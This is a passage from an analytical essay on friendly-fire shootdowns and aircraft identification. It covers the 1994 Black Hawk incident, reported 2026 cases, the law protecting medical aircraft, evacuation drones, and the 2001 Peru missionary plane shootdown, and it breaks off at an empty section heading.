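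The coalition radar aircraft directing the operation, known as an AWACS, was receiving the helicopters' IFF replies all this time, but this evidence that they were friendly did not reach the two pilots about to fire. The replies were intermittent from about seven minutes before the shoot-down, then continuous for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the AWACS crew to tell them apart.

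### What the controllers knew

The AWACS crew had spoken to the Black Hawks and tracked them. The controller for flights to and from the zone knew they had taken off for "Lima", but he did not know that this was the code name for Irbil and did not look it up. He thought they were still near the edge of the zone. He never handed them over to the controller for aircraft inside the zone, because AWACS crews did not normally do that with helicopters.

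When mountains blocked the signals from the Black Hawks, the letter H that marked them disappeared from the screens. The officer in charge of the controllers later explained that the crew did not know where the helicopters were and did not want to send commanders on the ground an inaccurate picture. That worry was reasonable, but it led to a worse error, because the picture then showed no friendly helicopters even though the crew had known there were some in the area.

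The lead pilot reported his contact to the AWACS twice. The first time, a controller said there was nothing on radar at that position. The second time, a controller confirmed the contact but did not mention that it might be friendly.

The crew was flying its first mission together in the region and had done one of the two simulator sessions the Air Force required. Stars and Stripes (1994), citing the official findings, reported that the mission commander had flown only once in the previous three months and was not qualified for the duty. Two experienced officers were on board to help, but Leveson and colleagues report that one was taking a break in the galley and the other had left to read and nap.

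### A look that lasted a few seconds

The rules required the F-15 pilots to identify the helicopters by eye, and each made one pass. The lead pilot estimated that he looked for three to four seconds, and the wingman, who stayed further away, looked for two to three. The board concluded that at their speed, height and distance, the pilots were unlikely to have seen the Black Hawks' markings.

The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Russian-made attack helicopters that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on their wings, where a Hind carries weapons. None of the Black Hawk pictures in the pilots' training had shown these tanks, and the Army had taken its photographs from the ground. The lead pilot asked the wingman to confirm the identification, and the wingman replied "Tally two", which the lead pilot understood as a yes. The wingman said later that he meant only that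 he could see two helicopters.

The pilots' expectations probably mattered as much as what they saw. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in a brief pass a Black Hawk with fuel tanks looks like a Hind half the time, and a real Hind always does. A pilot who believes that only one in a thousand helicopters in the zone is friendly will be 99.95% sure that one that looks like a Hind is Iraqi. If nine in ten are in fact friendly, the probability is only 18%. A line about friendly helicopters in the morning briefing would have helped the pilots more than a much longer look.

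The wingman told GAO, "We should have taken another pass". Under the threshold formula, sparing the helicopters for a few more minutes would also have carried almost no expected harm, even if they were Iraqi. They were slow, were not behaving aggressively, and were flying away from the area where the Kurds were sheltering. The officer running the mission from the ground calculated that the fighters could have gone back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could leave the zone.

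### What the inquiries found

The investigation board reported six weeks later that the chain of events began with unclear guidance from the operation's headquarters. It ended when the lead pilot misidentified the helicopters and the wingman failed to say that he had not identified them. An official familiar with the findings counted more than 130 mistakes.

GAO thought the board had left out an important failure by the pilots. Standing orders required them to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to a command officer aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop it, but they did not report this one. The officer had heard about the intercept anyway, but was still considering whether the helicopters were bait for a trap and did not expect the pilots to fire so soon. GAO found it hard to say whether a direct call would have changed the outcome.

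Several officials saw no reason for the pilots' haste. The general in charge attributed it partly to rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only previous fighter kill and were due to enter the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. His explanation is an opinion about motive that nobody could test. The pilots' accounts are also weak evidence, because both pilots faced possible prosecution when they gave them.

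The military investigated 14 officers. A court-martial tried only one, the AWACS officer in charge of the controllers, and acquitted him. Most of the others received reprimands or milder letters, and in 1995 the Air Force barred both F-15 pilots from flying duties for three years.

Commanders began to change procedures the day after the shoot-down. They put the helicopters' flight times in the daily order, had white stripes painted on their rotor blades, and gave them radios that could reach the fighters. They also restricted attacks on Iraqi helicopters and required every aircraft, before entering the zone, to confirm by voice that its Mode 4 worked.

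### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait shortly after seven in the morning. All six crew members ejected safely. The same day, US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

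That wording suggested missiles fired from the ground. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. It cited three people familiar with early reports, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026). An Iranian drone had just killed six American service members at a port in Kuwait, and Kuwaiti officials were nervous. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian summary of the same report, adds that Kuwaiti forces declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar.

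Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also cited sources who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. The two accounts may rest on the same early information, and the defence publisher Janes called the claim about a single fighter uncorroborated. Central Command's statement does not rule out that claim, since air defences include fighters.

Kuwait opened its own investigation, according to Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*. Neither country appears to have published its findings by early December, so it is not known whether the pilot sent an IFF query, whether the F-15s replied, whether a controller approved the attack, or whether Kuwait knew the American jets were coming. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* linked the case to automated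 weapons, but the published accounts describe a person firing.

If one pilot did fire all three missiles, a single misidentification led to the loss of three aircraft. The same could happen when a drone operator approves targets as a group, because one identification covers them all.

### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, where American forces were escorting merchant ships and blockading Iranian ports. An uncrewed boat rescued the pilot, according to a senior military official cited in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*.

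In a preliminary assessment two days later, Central Command gave the cause of the crash as "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". It said Iran had earlier launched several drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet.

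The full investigation was still under way on 6 December. Central Command had not said what type of aircraft fired, whether it had a crew, or who approved the shot. Iran's armed forces said another F-16 fired, but an Iranian news agency gave a conflicting account (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). No published account suggests that a machine chose the target by itself.

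The same day, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Its definition covers only attacks on American or allied forces, so a missile that hit an airliner by mistake would not count.

### A Russian helicopter, according to unofficial channels

The least certain case is from Russia's Voronezh region, where a Mi-8 military helicopter crashed on 1 October 2026 during a large Ukrainian drone attack. The Insider's *Three killed after Russian Su-35 downs Mi-8 helicopter in Voronezh Region* (2026) collected posts from several Russian and Ukrainian Telegram channels saying that a Russian Su-35 fighter had mistaken the helicopter for a drone and shot it down, killing its crew of three. Fighterbomber, one of the best-connected channels, reported the loss without explicitly giving a cause.

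Taradiuk (2026) noted the next day, in *Russian Mi-8 helicopter reportedly shot down in friendly-fire incident over Voronezh Oblast*, that Russian authorities had not confirmed the story and nobody had independently verified it. The number of channels reporting it is weak evidence, because they may have been repeating one another.

One channel said that the helicopter was taking off after a drone alert when the fighter attacked. If so, the raid put a friendly aircraft in the air just when the fighter's crew most expected enemies. A low, slow helicopter is also much easier to mistake for a drone than a jet is. Something similar may have happened in March, when Russian air defences shot down another Mi-8 during a drone attack, according to the Russian outlet Astra.

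### What the cases have in common

| | Under attack at the time? | Did the shooter know about the friendly flight? | When did the shooter's side decide it was hostile? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Iraq, 1994 | No | No, although controllers did | After one brief pass | 26 |
| Kuwait, March 2026 | Yes | Not published | Reportedly on first radar contact | 0 |
| Voronezh, October 2026 (unconfirmed) | Yes | Not known | Not known | 3 |
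| Hormuz, December 2026 | Shortly after Iranian launches | Not published | Not published | 0 |

The three cases from 2026 all happened during or soon after an attack. An attack brings more hostile aircraft, as at Grozny, but the defenders also send up their own fighters and helicopters. The hostile share of the traffic may therefore rise much less than the tension does. If ten drones arrive and ten friendly aircraft take off to hunt them, a contact picked at random is only 50% likely to be hostile.

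Only the 1994 inquiries documented a failure to share flight information. A similar failure is a reasonable suspicion in the later cases, since pilots who know where their own side is flying seldom fire there. A better-documented recent example occurred at sea in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 on a refuelling mission and nearly hit another. Navy investigators partly blamed a lack of joint training and cohesion across the group of ships and aircraft (Mishra, 2025, *US Navy releases reports on operational mishaps involving USS Truman*).

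An early hostile label matters because later evidence has to overcome it. The F-15 pilots in 1994 had no formal label, but they believed no friendly helicopters were in the zone, which had much the same effect. They dismissed a friendly IFF reply as a fault and took a vague radio call as confirmation.

### Human approval and looser rules

Human approval did not prevent the shootdown of the Black Hawks. The lead pilot decided to fire and cleared the wingman to do the same, while the controllers and the command officer had a chance to object. All of them either lacked the same piece of information or did not connect it with the contact in front of them.

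Approval had worked a week earlier, when two F-15 pilots were preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft. The command officer on the AWACS told them to stop because he thought the aircraft was outside the no-fly zone and might be bait. The pilots ignored several calls before they obeyed. He could intervene because he had information they lacked and enough time to use it. His superiors supported him and reminded the pilots that the command officer had the final say. Officials told GAO that they had designed the operation's orders to slow such encounters down.

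A shoot-first rule would have removed that delay and let the F-15 pilots fire as soon as the IFF query failed, without flying closer, calling the AWACS a second time or asking each other what they saw. The 26 people would still have died, but sooner. Other helicopter crews might have died before them, because some of the radar lock-ons that the Black Hawk pilots had complained about could have ended in a missile launch.

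A drone might have avoided some of the pilots' mistakes. The lead pilot stayed high for as long as possible for fear of ground fire, other aircraft and hitting the terrain, whereas a drone could have made a second, lower pass despite those dangers. It also would not have been competing with the F-16s for a kill. But software trained to recognise Black Hawks from the same photographs, which were taken from the ground and showed them without the fuel tanks, could have misidentified them too. And unless somebody had sent the drone the helicopters' flight plan or the IFF replies that the AWACS was receiving, it would have operated on the same false assumption that no friendly helicopters were there.

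## Medical aircraft and what the law requires before an attack

The law of war protects some enemy aircraft, especially those that carry the wounded. Most of the rules are in two treaties. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 binds every state and covers medical aircraft in articles 36 and 37. Additional Protocol I of 1977 binds most states, though not the United States, and covers them at greater length in articles 24 to 31 and in an annex on signals.

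### Where the law protects a medical aircraft

Article 36 of the 1949 convention covers aircraft used only to remove the wounded and sick or to carry medical staff and equipment. The enemy may not attack them while they fly at heights, at times and on routes that both sides have specifically agreed on. They must carry the red cross or another recognised emblem, stay out of enemy territory unless the enemy agrees, and obey every order to land, though they may fly on after an inspection. Article 37 lets them cross neutral countries on similar terms if they give notice.

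Barrett (2018), in *MEDEVAC and the Future*, uses the Red Cross's published commentaries on the treaty to explain this strictness. Air-defence crews could already hit aircraft they couldn't see, so a painted cross was not enough and the other side had to know the route. But enemies seldom agree on routes, especially for a helicopter collecting someone who has just been shot. Barrett, a US Army helicopter pilot, writes that American medevac crews fly straight to the casualty without any agreed route, and thinks no pilot would realistically land for an enemy inspection. Since 2009 the American standard has been to get urgent cases to the next level of care within an hour.

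Protocol I relaxed the need for agreement, which now varies with who controls the ground below the aircraft. Its definition of a medical aircraft, quoted in Greenwood's (2022) article on small drones, covers military and civilian aircraft, permanent or temporary, as long as a competent authority controls them and has assigned them exclusively to medical transport. Their crews may not gather intelligence, seek any military advantage, or carry more than light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* (Richard, 2019) prints the Protocol's articles alongside American views of each.

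| Where the medical aircraft is flying | Does it need the enemy's agreement? | What the enemy must do |
|---|---|---|
| Over land its own side controls | No, but notice is advisable within range of enemy missiles | Respect and protect it |
| Over the front line, or land whose control is unclear | Only an agreement makes protection fully effective | Respect it after recognising it, even without an agreement |
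| Over land the enemy controls | Yes | If it strays in without one, and the enemy recognises it, make all reasonable efforts to order it to land or take other measures, and allow it time to comply before any attack |

The first row matters most for a drone patrolling in hostile airspace, because an enemy ambulance helicopter there is usually flying over its own side's territory and needs nobody's permission. Protocol I gives medical aircraft deep behind enemy lines stronger protection than those at the front, so the drone has less legal freedom to fire on them.

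When one side asks for agreement, it has to give the number of aircraft, their flight plans and how to recognise them. The other side must accept, refuse or suggest an alternative as quickly as possible, and rapidly pass the details to the military units concerned. That last duty addresses the kind of failure that preceded the Black Hawk shoot-down, when the flight plans existed but never reached the F-15 pilots.

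### Signals

The red cross is hard to see from the air. At 3.4 kilometres, a cross one metre wide is about the smallest detail that normal eyesight can make out, and a pilot has to be much closer to recognise its shape. The cross is also useless in the dark, which is why governments added a flashing blue light for medical aircraft in the 1970s, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*.

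Annex I to the Protocol describes the light and two signals that carry further. A crew can transmit an urgency call by radio, followed by words identifying the aircraft as a medical transport, and can set its transponder to a code reserved for medical aircraft. The annex doesn't fix that code, so one or both sides have to choose it and share it with the other side's air defences. Governments last amended the annex in 1993, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

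These signals identify an aircraft as medical but do not give it that status. Similarly, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which Richard quotes, states that legal protection does not depend on displaying the emblem. Pentagon lawyers who reviewed the Protocol denied that its references to signals were customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff found the articles on medical aircraft militarily acceptable, but predicted that such aircraft "may rarely be able to claim the new protection".

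### Precautions and doubt

Article 57 of Protocol I requires forces to do everything feasible before an attack to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special legal protection. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. Under article 52, if attackers are unsure whether something normally used for civilian purposes is helping the enemy's military action, they must presume that it is not.

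The rule on doubt fits an airliner well but not a military medevac helicopter such as a Black Hawk, which armies don't normally use for civilian purposes. The helicopter's crew relies instead on the duty to check for special protection and the separate duty to respect medical aircraft.

It is less clear how fully these articles apply when one aircraft attacks another. In its online casebook, the ICRC relies on article 49 to apply the Protocol's civilian protections to air attacks on targets on land. Article 49 also leaves much of the older law of air combat unchanged, while article 57 separately requires "all reasonable precautions" in the air to avoid civilian losses. The *HPCR Manual*, a 2009 expert restatement of the law of air warfare, removes most of the uncertainty. It calls for all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft in flight is a military objective, using evidence such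 as radio replies, transponder codes, flight behaviour and air traffic control data. The manual is not a treaty, but courts and military lawyers can use it as evidence of what the law is.

The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and President Reagan called it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". Israel, Turkey, Iran, India and Pakistan are not parties either, but Russia and Ukraine are. All these states remain bound by the 1949 conventions and customary law, and the American manual forbids deliberate attacks on any aircraft identified as medical, even if no agreement covers the flight.

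The 2016 edition of the American manual denied that customary law presumes civilian status in cases of doubt. Richard traces this to the Joint Chiefs' long-standing worry that such a presumption would be unworkable in combat. The Pentagon revised the passage in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. Britain joined the Protocol on the understanding that its presumption that people are civilians applies only where substantial doubt remains, and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

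None of these texts sets a numerical threshold for doubt. They don't require certainty, so an attack can be lawful and still turn out to be a mistake. But a force that fires whenever an aircraft is 51% likely to be hostile would have trouble arguing that it had no real doubt when there was a 49% chance that the aircraft wasn't hostile.

### A helicopter with a dead transponder

Suppose an enemy medevac helicopter is flying 50 metres above the ground at 250 kilometres an hour. Nobody has announced the flight, its transponder has failed, and an armed drone has just detected it.

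An aircraft is still a medical aircraft if its side has assigned it exclusively to medical work. Flying low or keeping radio silence doesn't change its status, and neither treaty makes a working transponder a condition of protection. A medical aircraft may lawfully fly unannounced over its own side's territory. At the front, its crew does so at their own risk. Over enemy-held land, an unannounced flight breaks the rules unless it got there through a navigation error or an emergency.

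The drone's side then has to find out what it can. It could check for notices of medical flights, call the helicopter on the emergency frequency, listen for the medical radio signal, or ask the operators of another radar where the flight began. It could also fly the drone closer and use its camera. If the drone detects the helicopter 70 kilometres away, the helicopter would need nearly 17 minutes to reach it, even flying straight towards it. If the helicopter appears from behind a hill ten kilometres away, it could reach the drone in less than two and a half minutes, which is still long enough for a radio call.

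A transport helicopter is rarely much of a threat to a jet drone, so waiting adds little risk to the drone. The main military reason to hurry is that the helicopter may be carrying soldiers to an attack. That possibility makes the consequences of sparing a hostile helicopter worse, but it doesn't make the helicopter more likely to be hostile.

If these checks show that the helicopter is medical, the drone must not attack it at the front or over land that the helicopter's own side controls. Over land that the drone's side controls, someone must first try to order the helicopter to land, or take some other measure, and give it time to comply. A drone that has no working link and can't speak to the pilot can't do this by itself, so its owner needs another way to give the order or must set the drone to let the helicopter go by default.

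A shoot-first rule, as defined here, breaches the duty to verify targets, although a commander might argue that it complies because it exempts aircraft that the drone has positively identified as protected. The law requires the drone's side to keep trying to identify the helicopter for as long as that is feasible, but the rule treats a failure to identify it as enough to justify an attack. If the drone has the time and sensors for another check but is instructed to fire without making one, its side has not taken feasible precautions. The people who wrote and approved the instructions are responsible for that.

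Removing the rule would not make the crew safe. An attacker might make every feasible check, get no answer, reasonably conclude that the helicopter is on a combat mission, and fire. That could be lawful even if everyone on board was a patient or a medic. Flying low to avoid being shot can make this mistake more likely, because attack helicopters also fly low.

Medical crews have reason to doubt that markings will protect them. Barrett reports that American medevac crews in Vietnam had 3.3 times the casualty rate of crews on other helicopter missions, and that insurgents in Afghanistan fired on one unit's aircraft 57 times in six months. Barrett concludes that the enemy does not care about the Geneva Conventions. The US Army said it knew of no deliberate attempt to target medevac aircraft. The figures don't show whether the attacks were deliberate, because these helicopters fly to places where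 people are already shooting.

In Afghanistan, the British and the US Air Force evacuated casualties in unmarked helicopters armed with machine guns, and Barrett wants the Army to consider removing its red crosses too. The law does not protect an armed, unmarked helicopter as a medical aircraft, although it still protects the medical staff on board. If more forces arm their medical helicopters and remove the markings, a drone's software will have fewer marked examples to recognise and stronger statistical grounds for classifying an unmarked helicopter as a combat aircraft.

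### Britain and the German rescue seaplanes

Supporters of firing first can reply that an enemy will exploit any symbol that protects an aircraft from attack. In July 1940, Britain accused Germany of doing this with white seaplanes that carried red crosses. The seaplanes belonged to the German air force's sea rescue service, which rescued downed airmen, including British ones.

The Air Ministry set out its evidence in a statement printed in Grey River Argus' *German “Red Cross” Planes* (1940). RAF crews had seen the seaplanes flying over British convoys a few miles from the coast, and the ministry said the seaplanes were sending back valuable reconnaissance. Early that month the British had forced two of them down. One aircraft's log book showed that a German general had used it for military communications and that it had been used in making fake war films.

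Britain then sent Germany and Italy a notice, also carried in United Press Association's *Red Cross Abused*, saying it would respect aircraft directly evacuating the sick and wounded under the Geneva Convention. But it would not give them immunity over areas where fighting was in progress, or when they approached British territory or ships. Aircraft that ignored these limits would fly "at their own risk and peril". On 28 July, British fighters shot down two marked seaplanes that had approached the coast alongside German fighters.

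Part of this had a sound legal basis. The 1929 Geneva Convention, then in force, barred medical aircraft from flying over the firing line or enemy territory without permission. It protected the evacuation of casualties, but did not clearly cover searches at sea for pilots who might be unhurt. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, later argued that rescued pilots would come back to bomb British civilians. This was a weaker reason, because it would also justify attacking any ambulance whose patient might recover.

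The evidence for misuse also came from the British government, which wanted to shoot the seaplanes down and was expecting an invasion. The National Archives' *Report on German planes* (1940) contains a British warning about a possible gas attack, prompted partly by two white seaplanes seen cruising near Deal. The RAF shot down one and let the other go after its fighters had circled it.

Germany protested, then armed its rescue aircraft, painted them in camouflage and removed their red crosses. Britain no longer faced rescue planes spying under a protected emblem, but airmen in the water could not now rely on an unarmed rescue plane that both sides would recognise.

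Protocol I deals with this kind of abuse one aircraft at a time. Article 28 forbids using medical aircraft for reconnaissance or to shield military targets, and bars them from searching for casualties at the front or over enemy-held areas without prior agreement. Under article 30, a force can order a suspicious aircraft to land for inspection if it is flying over land the force controls or whose control is unclear, and can seize it if it has broken the rules. The Protocol also bans killing or capturing an enemy by pretending to be protected. Article 20 prohibits reprisals against protected people and objects, so misuse of the red cross by one aircraft does not permit an attack on a genuine medical aircraft.

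The 1940 case supports this approach better than it supports firing on sight, because Britain found the incriminating log book by forcing a seaplane down. But this approach requires a landing place that the inspecting side controls. A drone 200 kilometres behind enemy lines has no such place, and an aircraft that refuses an order to land can fly home. The drone's operators can still photograph the aircraft, track its route and see whether it stays near the fighting or takes patients to a hospital. If they find that it is directing artillery, they can attack it for that reason, even if it has medical markings.

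### Drones that carry the wounded

*Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield* (Newdick, 19 October 2026) describes footage of a large six-rotor drone lifting a wounded soldier out of a Ukrainian battle zone. Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade and a military hospital gave details of the flight in Censor.NET's *Defence Forces carried out world’s first aerial evacuation from front line*. The soldier, 49-year-old Kostiantyn, had been wounded in both legs near Kupiansk and was alone at his post. Mines and Russian drones had ruled out the usual routes, and several attempts to evacuate him by other means, including a ground robot, had failed.

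The drone was a Heavy Shot Ayudag, built as a bomber. Its crew first dropped carabiners and video instructions to the wounded soldier, who then attached himself to a winch. One report put the flight at about 62 kilometres in an hour and 14 minutes, according to Defence24's *Ukrainians evacuated a wounded soldier using a heavy drone* (2026). Ukrainian forces describe the rescue as the first evacuation of its kind. The published accounts agree on the rescue itself but disagree about which brigade the soldier and the drone's operators belonged to.

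More such flights are likely. The Ukrainian military began testing StarGate, a drone designed for evacuation, in the same month, according to SlashGear's *A Ukrainian Drone Actually Saved Someone's Life In A Battlefield First* (2026). The US Army tested a similar method with a dummy in May, according to Jalopnik's *Ukraine Evacuates Wounded Soldier Via Giant Drone*. But the Ayudag carries no medic, so it can help only patients who will survive the trip untreated, as Jalopnik points out. SlashGear's suggestion that it makes helicopters obsolete therefore goes much too far.

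On radar, an evacuation drone would be almost impossible to tell from a bomber, because it may be the same machine. Armed forces normally use the Ayudag to carry munitions and other heavy loads, according to New Atlas' *Ukrainian hexacopter drone executes world-first aerial medevac*. It weighs 98 kilograms, and any red cross that fit on it would be too small to see from the distances at which air defences normally fire. None of the accounts mentions a red cross on the drone. If one heavy-drone flight in a thousand were an evacuation (an invented figure), a crew that could see only the type of drone would be right 999 times out of 1,000 by assuming that the flight was military.

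When an uncrewed evacuation aircraft is returning with a patient, the person hanging underneath would be strong evidence of an evacuation, and a nearby thermal camera might show them. On the way to the patient it carries nobody, so a mistaken shot would destroy only the machine, but the patient may lose their only means of evacuation.

Such a drone can still qualify as a medical aircraft because the Protocol covers temporary medical transports. A converted bomber could be one for as long as a competent authority assigns it only to medical work. It would lose that status, at least for the outward flight, if it carried ammunition to the front and a casualty back on the same mission. Barrett quotes a Red Cross commentary that makes the same distinction for transport planes that take soldiers forward and return with the wounded.

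Greenwood sees two further problems. A drone steers with cameras and other sensors, which an enemy could call intelligence equipment, and the small consumer models in that article could not answer a radio call or obey an order to land. The first objection can be answered because the Protocol allows equipment intended solely for navigation, communication or identification. The Joint Chiefs also wanted to make clear that medical aircraft could carry encrypted communications for those purposes. But if the operator records Russian positions on the way to the patient, the objection is valid.

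The Ayudag used in October had a satellite link to a human operator, who could in principle obey an order to land if the other side had a way to contact them. Near the front, without an agreement between the two armies, the drone flies at its own risk until the enemy recognises it as a medical aircraft. The Geneva Conventions protect the wounded person separately, so an enemy operator who recognises a casualty on the winch may not deliberately attack that person, whatever the status of the drone.

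Uncrewed evacuation may also change what armies owe to the other side's wounded. *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime* notes that forces often excuse themselves from helping enemy casualties because of the danger to their own people. That excuse is harder to defend if a drone can carry the wounded without a stretcher team. Evacuating them by drone would also give both sides a reason to agree on a signal for these flights.

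### Digital emblems and weapons that recognise symbols

A red cross that computers could read and check might help armed drones recognise medical aircraft. The ICRC has worked on a digital emblem since 2020 and has settled on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. The emblem is a hard-to-forge cryptographic signature that shows who vouches for a protected asset. The ICRC presented a prototype, developed with the Swiss university ETH Zurich, on 9 July 2026.

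The prototype is meant to warn hackers away from hospital servers and other online systems. The engineering draft *Digital Emblems* (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) defines such emblems more broadly, as a way for an asset to signal that others should protect it or treat it in a specific way. The ICRC's *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) reports that the body responsible for internet standards has formally taken up the work. Testing will take several more years, Swissinfo reports, and governments would then have to amend Annex I or negotiate a new protocol before the emblem had the legal standing of a red cross.

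A version for aircraft would have to work by radio, at long range and without an internet connection. An ambulance helicopter could transmit a signed message, and a drone could check it against keys loaded before take-off. The message would need to include the time and the helicopter's position, or an enemy could record and replay it from a bomber. Even then, the signature would show only that a recognised authority had vouched for the flight, not that the authority was honest or that nobody had stolen the transmitter.

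The helicopter would also broadcast its position to forces that might attack it anyway. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that visibility has tended to improve protection since 1864, when some people feared that marked ambulances would attract more fire. That is encouraging for wars in which both sides want to obey the law, but crews who believe the enemy is hunting them will probably switch the transmitter off. Nobody can therefore tell who a crew is from a missing digital emblem, just as nobody can tell from a missing IFF reply.

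Two Australian researchers, Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, have proposed putting some of the responsibility on the weapon instead. Under their proposal, which they call "minimally just AI", weapons would carry software that recognises signs of surrender and protected symbols such as the red cross, and breaks off the attack when it finds them. The software would only have to recognise some of the things that nobody may attack, which is far easier than judging whether a target is lawful. People would remain responsible for choosing the target.

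The proposal would help when a drone loses its link, because the software could still stop an attack after the operator no longer can. If the software fails to detect a red cross, the result is no worse than without it. A false detection, however, would make the drone spare a target it could lawfully have destroyed, which matters most when the drone is defending people.

The objection from 1940 applies here too. An enemy that learned how the software worked could protect its bombers by painting red crosses on them, without having to deceive a person. Letting an operator override the software would reduce that problem, but it would bring back the operator's mistakes and would not help when the link is down. Misusing the emblem is already unlawful, but the threat of a later trial does little to protect a force under attack.

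Commanders may also overestimate what the software can do. It would not recognise an airliner, an unmarked rescue helicopter or the Ukrainian drone, because none of them carries a symbol it could read. If commanders loosened their rules because they believed the weapon would recognise what to spare, the software could lead to more mistaken attacks. It makes sense as an addition to careful identification, but it is a poor reason to adopt a shoot-first rule.

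Distance also limits recognition of the red cross. A missile diving on a hospital gets a steadily better view of the emblem on the roof, but a drone in combat beyond visual range fires at a radar track. The medevac helicopter with the dead transponder would be safe only if the drone flew close enough to see the helicopter's markings before firing, or if the missile carried a camera that could recognise them in time to turn away.

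## Humanitarian and private flights, and why interception procedures break down

Fighters normally intercept an unidentified civil aircraft by flying close enough to identify it and, if necessary, leading it to an airport. Small private planes need this check more than airliners do, because they often fly without a flight plan or a working transponder. Aid flights can be just as hard to identify. A plane carrying food or engineers doesn't have the special protection of a medical aircraft, and it may be landing on a dirt strip in a war zone.

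### The ban on shooting, and what forces should do instead

In 1983 a Soviet military aircraft shot down a Korean airliner that had flown over Soviet territory. Governments responded the next year by adding article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* prohibits states from firing on civil aircraft in flight and from endangering the people on board during an interception.

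The article does not change states' rights under the United Nations Charter, including the right to self-defence. In 1994, US Justice Department lawyers concluded that self-defence against an attack was the only recognised exception, and that the article ruled out shooting down suspected drug planes. The United States had not yet ratified the article, but the lawyers saw some support for treating its rule as customary law. ICAO cited the article again in 2026, when it warned of a growing risk that forces would target civil aircraft or catch them in crossfire.

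In an interception, fighters approach from behind, often in pairs. One moves close enough to identify the aircraft, then flies where the pilot can see it and rocks its wings, which means "follow me". The pilot rocks the plane's wings in reply. The pilot should also call on the emergency frequency and set the transponder to code 7700, according to the US aviation manual, which the flight-training company Angle of Attack reproduces. If the fighter lowers its landing gear and flies along a runway, the pilot should land there. *NORAD / FAA Intercept Procedures*, a card of signals from the American pilots' association AOPA, also gives replies that a pilot who can't comply can make without a radio, such as flashing all the lights at regular intervals.

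Aid agencies try to make interception unnecessary by announcing their flights. Besides filing a flight plan with air traffic control, they usually tell the armed forces along the route what the aircraft looks like and when it will pass, then wait for an acknowledgement or a promise of safe passage. The notice helps only if it reaches the person who might fire, and over Iraq in 1994 the Black Hawks' flight plans never reached the F-15 pilots.

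### The missionary plane over Peru

On 20 April 2001 a Peruvian Air Force jet fired on a small floatplane that was taking an American missionary family home to Iquitos, on the Amazon. Veronica Bowers and her seven-month-old daughter, Charity, died. A bullet shattered the leg of the pilot, Kevin Donaldson, but he landed the burning plane on the river. Bowers's husband and son survived.

The jet belonged to Airbridge Denial, a joint US-Peruvian programme that stopped small planes carrying cocaine to Colombia. Peru's jets had no radar that could find such planes, so a CIA tracker aircraft led them to the target. A Peruvian officer on board the tracker relayed orders to the jet. The American crew had no say in whether the jet fired.

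The United States had suspended its help in 1994, partly because government lawyers feared that Americans could be committing a crime by helping to destroy civil aircraft. Some officials also warned that mistakes were likely, according to the National Security Archive (2001). Congress then gave Americans immunity on condition that Peru had procedures to protect innocent people. Peru's air force had to check for a flight plan, try the radio, give visual signals and fire warning shots before firing at a plane. A general or his deputy had to approve the warning shots and separately approve firing at the plane.

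Three American publications describe what happened instead. The U.S. State Department's *Peru Investigation Report* (2001) came from a joint inquiry with Peru that had no power to assign blame. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on a Review of United States Assistance to Peruvian Counter-Drug Air* (2001) was more critical. The CIA Inspector General's *Procedures Used in Narcotics Airbridge Denial Program in Peru, 1995-2001* (2008) compared the case with the programme's 14 earlier shootdowns and found the same failures in most of them.

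| Requirement | What happened to the missionary plane | Earlier shootdowns with the same failure (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion of drug trafficking | No intelligence on the flight, and nobody looked up its owner | 8 |
| Visual signals | None | 14 |
| Warning shots | Disputed | At least 8 |
| Approval by the right commanders | The officer on the tracker ordered warning shots without permission | 13 |
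| Time to respond | About ten minutes from the first radio call to the first shots | 9 |

In six of the earlier cases, less than two minutes separated the first warning from permission to fire.

According to the State Department, the jet's pilot fired warning shots, but they went upwards because the jet had to keep its nose up to fly slowly enough, and nobody on the floatplane noticed them. The Inspector General found no sign of any warning shots, and the American crew neither saw nor heard any. In either case, the family received no warning they could recognise.

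### Seven chances to identify one plane

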